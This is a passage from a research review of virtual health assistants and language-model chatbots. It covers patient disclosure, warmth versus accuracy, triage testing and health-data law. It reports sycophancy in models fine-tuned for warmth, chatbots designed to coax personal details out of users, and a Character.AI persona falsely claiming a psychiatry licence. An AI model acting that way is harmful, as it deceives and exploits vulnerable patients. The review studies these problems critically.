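Other recent research has mostly looked at different outcomes. *Digital Humans for Depression Assessment and Intervention Support* (Cao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of digital humans to assess and treat depression. *Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App*, a randomised trial with college students, varied whether an app's agent held a conversation and whether it moved. It measured the students' experience of the app and the change in their depressive symptoms over two weeks, not the quality of their answers. *Older adults' experience with virtual conversational agents for health data collection*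 tested a chatbot, Dokbot, with people aged 60 and over, comparing short, moderate and long forms within it. That design can show how much questioning older people will tolerate from a chatbot, but not whether they would answer a paper form differently.

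## Whether the findings hold for assistants driven by language models

Most of the experiments on disclosure used scripted agents. If a patient tells a scripted agent "I have a few drinks in the evening", it records the answer and moves on. An assistant driven by a language model can ask how many drinks, or connect the drinking with the bad sleep the patient mentioned earlier. It can also say something false about mixing alcohol with sleeping pills, which a scripted agent will do only if its script contains the mistake.

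### Warmth and competence over a whole conversation

In the clothing experiment by Ashrafi and colleagues, each of the six avatars only read out five questions, so participants had little except its clothes, face and voice to judge it by. When a language model drives the assistant, patients can also judge from each reply whether it noticed what they said and whether its next question makes sense. After ten minutes of conversation, a white coat probably matters less. The findings about clothing and first impressions are therefore the least likely to hold for these assistants. They were already weak, since many of the older adults in ter Stal's study had no preference between Sylvia and Egbert.

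Generic replies from scripted experts put people off. Language models may also avoid this problem, because they can respond to what the patient has just said.

Language models' ability to respond to what people say could make people less candid, though. In Schuetzler's 2018 experiment, people gave more socially desirable answers about drinking to a chatbot that responded to what they said. Language models respond far better than that chatbot did. If people hold back from a machine that seems to have an opinion of them, they might hold back more from a language model, even though they know no person is listening.

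People can see an agent as warmer without telling it more, and this finding is more likely to hold for assistants driven by language models. Cox's flossing experiment used a text chatbot, so the warmth came from wording, as it mostly does with a language model. Yazan and colleagues found something similar for trust with GPT-5.4, though their participants were discussing a flood barrier and had nothing personal to disclose.

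### Follow-up questions

Philip's scripted agent missed half of the patients with depression, perhaps because it could not ask the extra questions a psychiatrist would. A trial led by the University of Oxford, first published in 2025, shows that an assistant's performance can depend heavily on what it finds out. The trial asked 1,298 people in Britain to read medical scenarios and decide what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used their usual methods. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than the control group.

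One reason was that people often gave the model too little information. They were describing invented illnesses, so they had no reason to feel ashamed or to worry about an employer finding out. They presumably left things out because they didn't know what mattered. None of the four views of disclosure covers this in much depth, though it may also partly explain why Reis's participants wrote poorer symptom reports for a chatbot. A patient who doesn't realise that a stiff neck is important needs the assistant to ask about it more than they need it to seem kind or impressive.

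Those models are old, and newer ones seem to ask more questions. OpenAI says its GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave 60 written cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When the models could answer the patient's message freely, 37% of their answers contained at least one direct question. The share ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. Nobody replied to the questions, so the study can't show whether asking them led to better advice.

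Clinics could use this ability to take a patient's history before an appointment. For example, Shayaninasab and colleagues designed the chatbot EmoBot in 2024 for intake in mental health care. Testing whether such a system makes patients more candid is difficult, because an interviewer that asks more questions will collect more words than a form, even if patients are equally guarded with both. Researchers would do better to check the answers against records, or to give a comparison group the same follow-up questions in writing. They would also need real patients, because actors playing patients aren't disclosing anything about themselves.

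The evidence that chatbots and paper forms give similar scores is also weaker for assistants that ask follow-up questions. Schick's chatbot produced scores close to those from paper forms on distress and drinking, but it asked everybody the same questions. A language model might rephrase a question about hopelessness for one patient and suggest an answer to another. A clinic could avoid most of this problem by showing the official questions word for word and letting the model help only when a patient asks, though its explanations could still influence the answers.

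### Memory

People in Cox's experiments felt more comfortable discussing loneliness with a chatbot that promised to forget them, and exact quotes from earlier sessions raised privacy concerns. These findings may well hold for assistants driven by language models, since they concern what the assistant remembers rather than how it writes. An assistant that remembers what a patient said about drinking can ask better questions next month, but the patient loses the comfort of talking to a stranger.

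Some assistants start with a great deal of information about the user. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data. Someone who does so has disclosed more in a few taps than they might in an hour of conversation, without an embodied character persuading them to. The view that disclosure depends on the recipient fits this kind of sharing best, because the user is deciding whether to trust a company with their records.

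### Two language models with a face

Ashrafi, Vona and colleagues (2025), in *Size Matters*, connected an animated woman to a chatbot service called Convai and projected her onto a wall. They do not name the language model behind the service. The 23 participants each met her at five sizes, from about 175 cm tall down to 70 cm, with the smaller versions standing on furniture so that her face stayed at the same height. She greeted them and asked five health-related questions from a World Health Organization quality-of-life questionnaire.

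Size affected how attractive people found her, and they rated the 150 cm version significantly higher than the 100 cm one. It also affected how clear the system seemed, but no two sizes differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons. Ashrafi and colleagues report no significant effect of size on trust, or on a score that averaged responses to two statements, one about willingness to share sensitive data and the other about whether the agent would keep it secure.

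This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because a study of 23 people could easily miss a modest effect. It is even weaker evidence about warmth and competence, since the woman had the same friendly face and voice at every size. The examiner did not record what people told her, and the study had no scripted version for comparison. The paper's findings on gender are also inconsistent, because in the results women responded best to the slightly smaller avatar and men to the human-sized one, but the conclusion states that women tended to prefer the human-sized avatar.

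The other study, *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (Boumans, Cramer and colleagues, 2025), concerns a hospital avatar that gives information rather than collecting it. Radboud University and a hospital in Nijmegen developed the avatar, a virtual nurse on a wheeled touchscreen, to stand beside patients' beds. It runs on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and bases its answers on the hospital's brochures. The researchers showed 165 adults over 40 two videos, each just over a minute long. In one, a patient asked about a hip replacement, and in the other, a relative asked about delirium after surgery.

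| Rating of the avatar, from 0 to 6 | Average |
|---|---|
| Easy to use (hip video) | 4.61 |
| Trust (hip video) | 3.92 |
| Trust (delirium video) | 4.31 |
| Performs its task well (hip video) | 4.25 |
| Sociable (hip video) | 2.38 |
| Feels like a social presence (hip video) | 1.86 |

Viewers trusted the avatar moderately but saw it as barely social, which suggests that an assistant doesn't need much warmth to seem a reliable source of information. These results don't show whether viewers would have confided in it, because the people in the videos shared no personal information and the viewers never spoke to the avatar themselves.

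Boumans and colleagues also asked participants which features had contributed to trust. Of the five features, the written text of the answers scored highest, at 4.42, and the nurse's uniform scored lowest, at 3.43. The low score is weak evidence against the uniform, because people are often poor judges of what influenced them and no group saw the nurse without it. It is fairer to conclude that people value being able to read what a talking character says, which a clinic can provide cheaply.

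### Training a model to be warm

A designer can make a scripted agent warmer by rewriting its lines without changing the medical facts. A language model produces both its tone and its facts through the same process, so changing one may change the other. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making a model warmer affects its accuracy. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead people to infer good intentions, an idea they take from the stereotype content model.

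The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1 on the rewritten conversations. Before and after this training, they tested all five models with questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

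The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is above the average increase for any of the four tests. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

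This matters for the warmth view because a friendly agent is supposed to encourage patients to share their sadness and private beliefs. A patient might say that they feel hopeless and believe their tablets are poisoning them. If the results carry over, a model trained to be warm is more likely to agree than the original model, and the patient may not notice the error. In the Auckland study of video consultations, a more empathetic doctor also seemed more competent, so warmth could make an assistant seem more capable while making it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether users noticed the errors, so this last step is an inference.

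Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) had tried cold training with only two models. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also reduced accuracy, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

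Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute the explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and added a control that Ibrahim and colleagues lacked, in which the replies kept their original tone. Training on these unaltered replies also made models worse, as the results on medical exam questions clearly show.

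| Correct answers to medical questions | Before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 58% | 59% |

Here the warm tone itself barely lowered test performance. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between the long, varied training conversations and the short factual questions in the tests.

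It's unclear how this fits with the cold models, which trained on similar conversations without getting worse. Their terse, direct style may have hidden some of the damage by helping them on factual tests. The larger training set might also have done more harm.

Shi and colleagues found that most of the damage from warmth disappeared when they trained models on examples that resembled the tests, but models with a uniformly warm tone still did worse on a test of honesty under pressure. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%, compared with 42% when the tone varied with the task. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything also cut its score on general knowledge from 73% to 62%, while telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided the loss. A clinic could reasonably start with the second kind of instruction.

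Newer models still have trouble combining warmth and accuracy, at least when designers try to manage the trade-off with a simple instruction. *FIGS* (September 2026), a benchmark, tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were often sycophantic but seldom cold. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven failed more often to give users validation they deserved. About half of these new failures were severe.

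### ChatGPT Health and its triage test

Many people already tell language models about their health, mostly without any avatar. In January 2026, Axios reported that 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a dedicated service that month. OpenAI opened the service to adults in the United States on the web and iOS in July, and Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reported a wider release in November.

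Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health within days of its announcement and published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions between 9 and 11 January. They logged the underlying model as GPT-5-mini with "thinking" switched on. For each case, ChatGPT Health had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department at once.

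ChatGPT Health underrated 52% of the emergencies. This became the headline figure, but it comes from 64 answers about only two conditions. ChatGPT Health underrated a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. In a separate set of classic emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, it made no such mistake in 128 answers. It also sent people to a doctor unnecessarily in 65% of the answers about non-urgent cases.

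Two other results relate more directly to what patients disclose. In borderline cases, the advice shifted more often when the message said that family or friends had played down the symptoms (13.3% against 3.3%), mostly towards less urgent care. In both versions of another case, the patient reported suicidal thoughts and a method. A message about crisis help appeared all 16 times when the case described only symptoms and history, but never when it also included laboratory results and vital signs.

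A spokesperson for OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. This is a fair objection, because the model was told to answer with a single letter even if it would normally ask for more information. But the prompts also gave unusually precise, organised histories, and half of the cases included test results or other clinical measurements. Real patients leave things out, as they did in the Oxford trial, so a more realistic test could produce better or worse results.

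Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined how much the format of the prompts mattered. They could not use ChatGPT Health, so they gave the same cases to six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some prompts kept the original wording, and others stated the same facts as a patient might. The table shows how often the models rated the four emergency cases too low.

| Wording of the case | Answer with one letter | Answer in free text |
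|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's style | 21% | 50% |

The models appeared to do worse when they could answer in free text. But when the prompts were written in a patient's style, every free-text answer counted as a miss had advised the patient to be seen the same day, often with conditions such as going to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high. Other models then had to convert this advice into a single letter, and they chose the one for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the test itself had a large effect on the headline rate, and that a proper test would let the model ask questions and receive scripted answers. They also found that asthma described only by its symptoms remained a problem in every format, though their own clinician doubted that it needed the emergency department.

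OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Users may still ask it whether to go to hospital, and its tone does little to help them decide whether to believe the answer. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence in their advice on 112 psychiatric cases. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of the available ratings, including all 23 where they had underrated an emergency.

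In the experiment by Gratch and colleagues, the software's errors did not make people more guarded, but they made the character harder to use, so people could notice something was wrong. This result is less reassuring for language models, which can state mistakes confidently. Patients may keep confiding in a model that is wrong because they can't tell. Philip's finding that patients can rate an agent highly even when it performs badly probably applies to language models too, and it is more worrying when the agent also gives advice.

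### When an update changes the character

Mia's replies come from templates and will be the same next year unless somebody edits them. But a company can change a language model's manner for every user at once. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy. OpenAI also told Pulse Today that it continuously updates the model behind ChatGPT Health. The January test therefore can't show how the service behaves now, and a favourable test from the same month couldn't either.

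This makes any result about a particular assistant, including ratings of its warmth and competence, less likely to last. The problem matters most for clinics that follow patients over time. An update between admission and discharge could distort the apparent effect of treatment, as a switch from paper to an agent could, but the clinic might not know about the update.

Findings about who receives the data should hold better, because a model update doesn't change whether a patient's answers go to the clinic or to an employer. A clinic can also ask its supplier to keep one version of the model running, but it would need to keep the instructions fixed too. *FIGS* found that even a three-sentence prompt about accuracy made three out of four assistants worse at validating users.

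## Whether more disclosure serves the patient

Most studies of virtual health assistants treat more disclosure as a success, and there is a good case for this. A doctor who knows how much a patient drinks can avoid prescribing a medicine that reacts badly with alcohol. A clinic that learns a patient feels hopeless can offer help sooner. Since many patients stay silent to avoid judgement, an assistant that made it easier to speak could lead to better diagnoses and earlier treatment.

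The experiments don't show that disclosing more helps patients, because most ended once people had answered. An answer helps only if somebody reads it and can act on it. The soldiers who reported more symptoms to a virtual human than on their official form might get treatment sooner if a therapist saw their answers, but might lose a posting if a superior did. Reporting more symptoms can also lead to unnecessary treatment, for example if a single bad dream counts as a sign of disorder.

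The main objection to treating disclosure as a success is that a pleasant face can win trust that the data handling doesn't deserve.

### Two assistants with the same face

Suppose a hospital and a free phone app use the same animated nurse, with the same voice and script. The hospital sends patients' answers to the clinician treating them and keeps the answers in the medical record. The app company keeps the answers indefinitely and uses them to sell advertising. A patient who judges by the nurse's manner will trust both assistants equally, even though the hospital's is more trustworthy.

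Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe trust as calibrated when it matches what a machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. In a case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators showed distrust when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

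Lee and See wrote about capabilities, so applying calibration to data practices extends their idea. The extension seems reasonable because they define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and keeping a diagnosis private is one such goal. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| | Hospital's assistant | App company's assistant |
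|---|---|---|
| Trust it deserves | 8 | 3 |
| Patient's trust | 7 | 7 |
| Error | 1 too low | 4 too high |
| Patient's trust if the nurse seems warmer | 8 | 8 |
| New error | None | 5 too high |

Making the virtual nurse warmer raises trust, which helps a patient who trusts the hospital's assistant too little but worsens the mistake of one who already trusts the app too much. Whether a designer should make a character more trusted therefore depends on who will use it.

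The patient in the example also can't tell the two assistants apart. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and here the resolution is zero. A better face can't improve it, because both assistants would have that face, but it could improve if patients were told who will read their answers.

Trust can also depend on the task. A patient might reasonably trust the hospital's assistant to record a pain score but not to decide whether chest pain is an emergency.

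### Chatbots that set out to collect personal details

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's manner could win this kind of undeserved trust. They randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of several text chatbots based on language models, some ordinary and the rest designed to collect personal information. They explained the full purpose only afterwards, when people could withdraw their data.

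The chatbots that collected details used one of three approaches. Direct chatbots simply asked for details. Benefit-first chatbots helped with the person's request before asking. Empathetic chatbots also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people and promised confidentiality.

| Chatbot's manner | Personal details obtained | Perceived privacy risk | People whose false details the researchers confirmed |
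|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewest | Lower | 3 |
| Empathetic | More | Lower | 4 |
| Direct | Most | Higher | 16 |
| Benefit-first | Most | Higher | 17 |

King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that chatbots designed to collect personal information obtained up to 12.5 times more of it, and calls the empathetic manner the most effective. However, the direct and benefit-first chatbots obtained significantly more details than the empathetic one, and did not differ significantly from each other.

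The empathetic chatbots did better in other respects. People trusted them about as much as the ordinary ones and were no more likely to say that they had given false information. One person who used a direct chatbot felt "like I was being interrogated". Nobody reported discomfort with an empathetic one, although a few people found its stories inauthentic. The last column of the table covers just 40 people, because Zhan and colleagues could check only some of the details against the recruitment platform's records, but it fits what people said about their own honesty.

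Pfeifer and Bickmore's animated counsellor got fewer but more accurate reports than a form did. A clinic would usually welcome fewer answers if they were more accurate, but so would a fraudster, and people won't necessarily feel uneasy with a fraudster who seems kind.

Participants mostly revealed their age, hobbies and country, and mentioned health conditions and income less often. They knew they were in a study, so they may have assumed, correctly, that their data was fairly safe. The empathetic chatbots combined sympathy with a promise of confidentiality, so it's unclear from the experiment which of the two put people at ease.

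Zhan and colleagues also tried a voluntary form, which offered a more personalised chat in return for details. Only 24% of people disclosed anything on it, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a chatbot designed to collect personal details. But the most forthcoming people in this experiment were talking to chatbots that were not designed to serve their interests, so the gap alone may not justify replacing a health service's forms with chatbots.

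### The case for limited trust

In *Trustworthy Embodied Conversational Agents for Healthcare*, Lupetti, Hagens and colleagues (2023) argue that a little distrust might be healthy if the danger is overtrust. They tested two prototypes at a hospital in Rotterdam with 25 participants: 18 women attending a programme on health before and during early pregnancy, and seven of the women's partners. Some used a text chatbot, and the others talked to Robin, a cartoon woman in the hospital's white coat. A researcher in the next room secretly operated both, and the team told participants afterwards.

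Each prototype had two styles. In one, the agent attributed its advice to experts and kept to the facts. In the other, it presented the same advice as its own and was more caring and personal. The sessions lasted about five minutes, and a researcher then interviewed the participants.

Robin's coat and face made little difference. One participant thought other clothing would have had the same effect, and two had paid little attention to Robin's appearance. Its style seemed to matter more. Five of the six people who met the caring Robin mostly liked it. Four of the five who met the Robin that cited experts were uneasy and felt they were talking to an automated system with standard answers.

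Lupetti and colleagues had expected references to experts to make Robin seem more competent, but they still found the result encouraging. Participants would accept Robin for routine questions but wanted a nurse for anything serious, which suggests they understood its limits. On this view, an agent that keeps reminding patients that its knowledge comes from others could discourage them from relying on it too much.

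The experiment gives this argument little support. The style that cited experts was also colder. It had no small talk, and in one sample line Robin hurried the patient on "because of our limited time". Participants may have disliked the coldness without learning anything about what Robin could do. Unease can also leave trust miscalibrated. If Robin could safely handle a routine questionnaire, a patient who refused to answer it would trust Robin too little, which Lee and See would also count as a mistake.

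Lupetti and colleagues did not measure what patients disclosed. They had assumed that the hospital's reputation would reassure people about privacy, and few participants raised the subject. One said after using the chatbot that "you do want to know who is behind it", but nobody who met Robin raised such a concern. With 11 participants, this difference could easily be chance, but it would be worrying if a face led patients to ask fewer questions about their data.

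### Telling patients that the avatar is artificial

Labelling an assistant as AI is a simpler way to correct a patient's trust. In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance* (2026), Sartore and Signori tested how people respond to health advice from an openly artificial source. They showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a message recommending either a mammogram or psychotherapy. The message came from a human professional for some women and from a realistic avatar of the same person, clearly labelled as AI, for others.

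| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Labelled avatar | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.08 | 5.73 |
| Accuracy | 5.25 | 5.64 |
| Intention to act on the message | 4.82 | 4.72 |

The women trusted the labelled avatar less but were about as willing to follow its advice. Judging by the published averages, the avatar is unlikely to have reduced their intention to do so by more than about 0.3 points. Sartore and Signori suggest that when a message concerns something as serious as cancer, people think about the message more than about who delivers it. They conclude that health services can disclose that an avatar is artificial without losing influence.

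This conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested, because no group saw the avatar without a label. The experiment compared a human with a labelled avatar, so it can't isolate the effect of the label. The average may also hide how women responded to each type of care, since the effect of the source on their intentions differed between mammograms and psychotherapy (p = 0.030) and the paper doesn't give separate averages. Sartore and Signori also report that the women found the avatar eerier, but their average eeriness scores are higher for the human (5.25 against 4.38), perhaps because higher scores on that scale meant less eerie.

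The study measured intentions to follow advice, so it doesn't show whether patients would confide in a labelled avatar. If people disclose because no one is judging them, a label might even encourage disclosure, because patients would know that no person is listening.

### "Dr." and the white coat

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, extends the state's existing rules on health care professional titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such titles in its advertising or functionality. It also prohibits any "term, letter, or phrase" implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use is a separate violation, so an avatar introducing itself as a doctor to 1,000 patients could count as 1,000 violations.

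A company that used either of Ashrafi's two doctor avatars to give health advice in California would probably break the law, because both had "Dr." before their names. It's less clear whether a doctor's coat would be unlawful, because the bill covers words and letters and doesn't mention clothing or images. A coat with "MD" on the badge would be risky. A plain coat might be lawful under the bill, though California's general laws against misleading advertising could still apply. It's unclear whether a notice such as "I am an AI" would make "Dr." acceptable. It would make it harder to argue that patients thought a human was advising them, but the title could still imply a licence that the system doesn't have.

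The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) considers avatars as well as text, quoting an article about social media videos in which lifelike avatars pose as medical experts to sell unproven products. The committee also notes that California already requires clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and to explain how to contact a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message.

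The bill may change enforcement more than the rules. In the *Legislative Analysis* (2025), staff at the Medical Board of California say they think the law on practising medicine already prohibited this conduct. They planned to have a new code for tracking complaints ready in January 2026.

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a site where users create and talk to fictional characters, under its older law. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator told a character called Emilie, a "Doctor of psychiatry", that he felt sad and empty. When he asked, Emilie claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid number. Users had already interacted with the character about 45,500 times. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five other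 sites also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers.

Many users of such sites presumably know that they are reading fiction. But someone who describes their depression because they believe Emilie is a psychiatrist is mistaken about both her competence and her duty of confidentiality.

### Who may use the answers

European rules cover labels, manipulation and data separately. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A cartoon like Robin may be obviously artificial, but a realistic avatar on a video call probably isn't. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) dates enforcement of the new transparency rules to 2 August 2026. *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that penalties under the Act's rules for high-risk systems are on hold,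 but this does not affect the duty to tell people about a chatbot.

Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if a technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A friendly voice wouldn't meet that test, but a false promise of confidentiality might if it led someone to reveal a psychiatric history that then reached their employer. According to the Act's preamble, the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, including psychological treatment and physical rehabilitation, so it is unlikely to affect a clinic like Mia's.

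Neither rule covers where patients' answers go. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs that. Its Article 9 prohibits organisations from processing health data unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent for a specific purpose. Another covers diagnosis and care by professionals with a duty of secrecy, so a hospital doesn't always need explicit consent to use a patient's answers in treatment. An app company usually does, and consent to receive exercise advice would not allow the company to sell the answers to advertisers.

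Explicit consent protects patients less if the animated nurse asks for it. A character that encourages patients to talk about their drinking could also encourage them to agree to things they haven't read. The GDPR requires consent to be informed and freely given, but a regulator would find it hard to judge how much the nurse's kind manner had influenced a patient's decision.

In the United States, legal protection for what patients disclose depends mainly on who runs the assistant. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, most health care providers, and companies that handle patient information for them. It would therefore normally cover the hospital's animated nurse and the supplier that stores the answers. It generally wouldn't cover the same nurse in an app that a company offers directly to consumers, though the patient couldn't tell this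 from the nurse's appearance. It also generally wouldn't cover medical records that a patient chooses to send to such an app.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can fill part of this gap by acting against companies that deceive consumers. In 2023 it accused BetterHelp, an online therapy company, of promising to keep health information private and then sharing it with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. The information came partly from the company's intake questionnaire. The FTC also alleged that BetterHelp had displayed a seal that implied compliance with HIPAA, though no government agency had reviewed its practices. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million but did not admit wrongdoing. The seal probably made people think that medical rules applied, much as a white coat on an avatar does.

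The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires many health apps not covered by HIPAA to tell users about a breach. The agency counts sharing data without permission as a breach, and first used the rule in 2023, against the prescription discount company GoodRx. This enforcement comes after the data has been shared, so it does little to help someone whose employer has already seen it.

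### What strict limits could cost

One objection to strict rules is that they protect people who would have spoken anyway and harm those who now tell nobody. Suppose 100 patients at a clinic drink heavily. Forty admit it on a form, and 50 would admit it to a friendly assistant. If a long privacy warning drove away 15 of those 50, only 35 would admit it, fewer than on the form. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how large either effect would be. But the worry is realistic, because more than half of the people who registered for the survey by Herbert and colleagues left before giving consent, for whatever reason.

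Bans on AI therapy chatbots could do more harm. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Someone in one of these states who can't afford a therapist, or can't bear to talk to one, may not find a human to talk to instead. They may say nothing, or use a general chatbot that wasn't designed for therapy.

The reply is much weaker against rules on titles and data. Medical clothing and titles did not make people detectably more comfortable sharing information, so few patients are likely to withhold it because a character has lost its title. A ban on selling answers to advertisers doesn't change the conversation at all. British troops reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress when their questionnaires had no space for a name, so strict limits on data could encourage some patients to disclose what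 they would otherwise withhold, as long as they know about the limits and believe that the organisation will keep to them.
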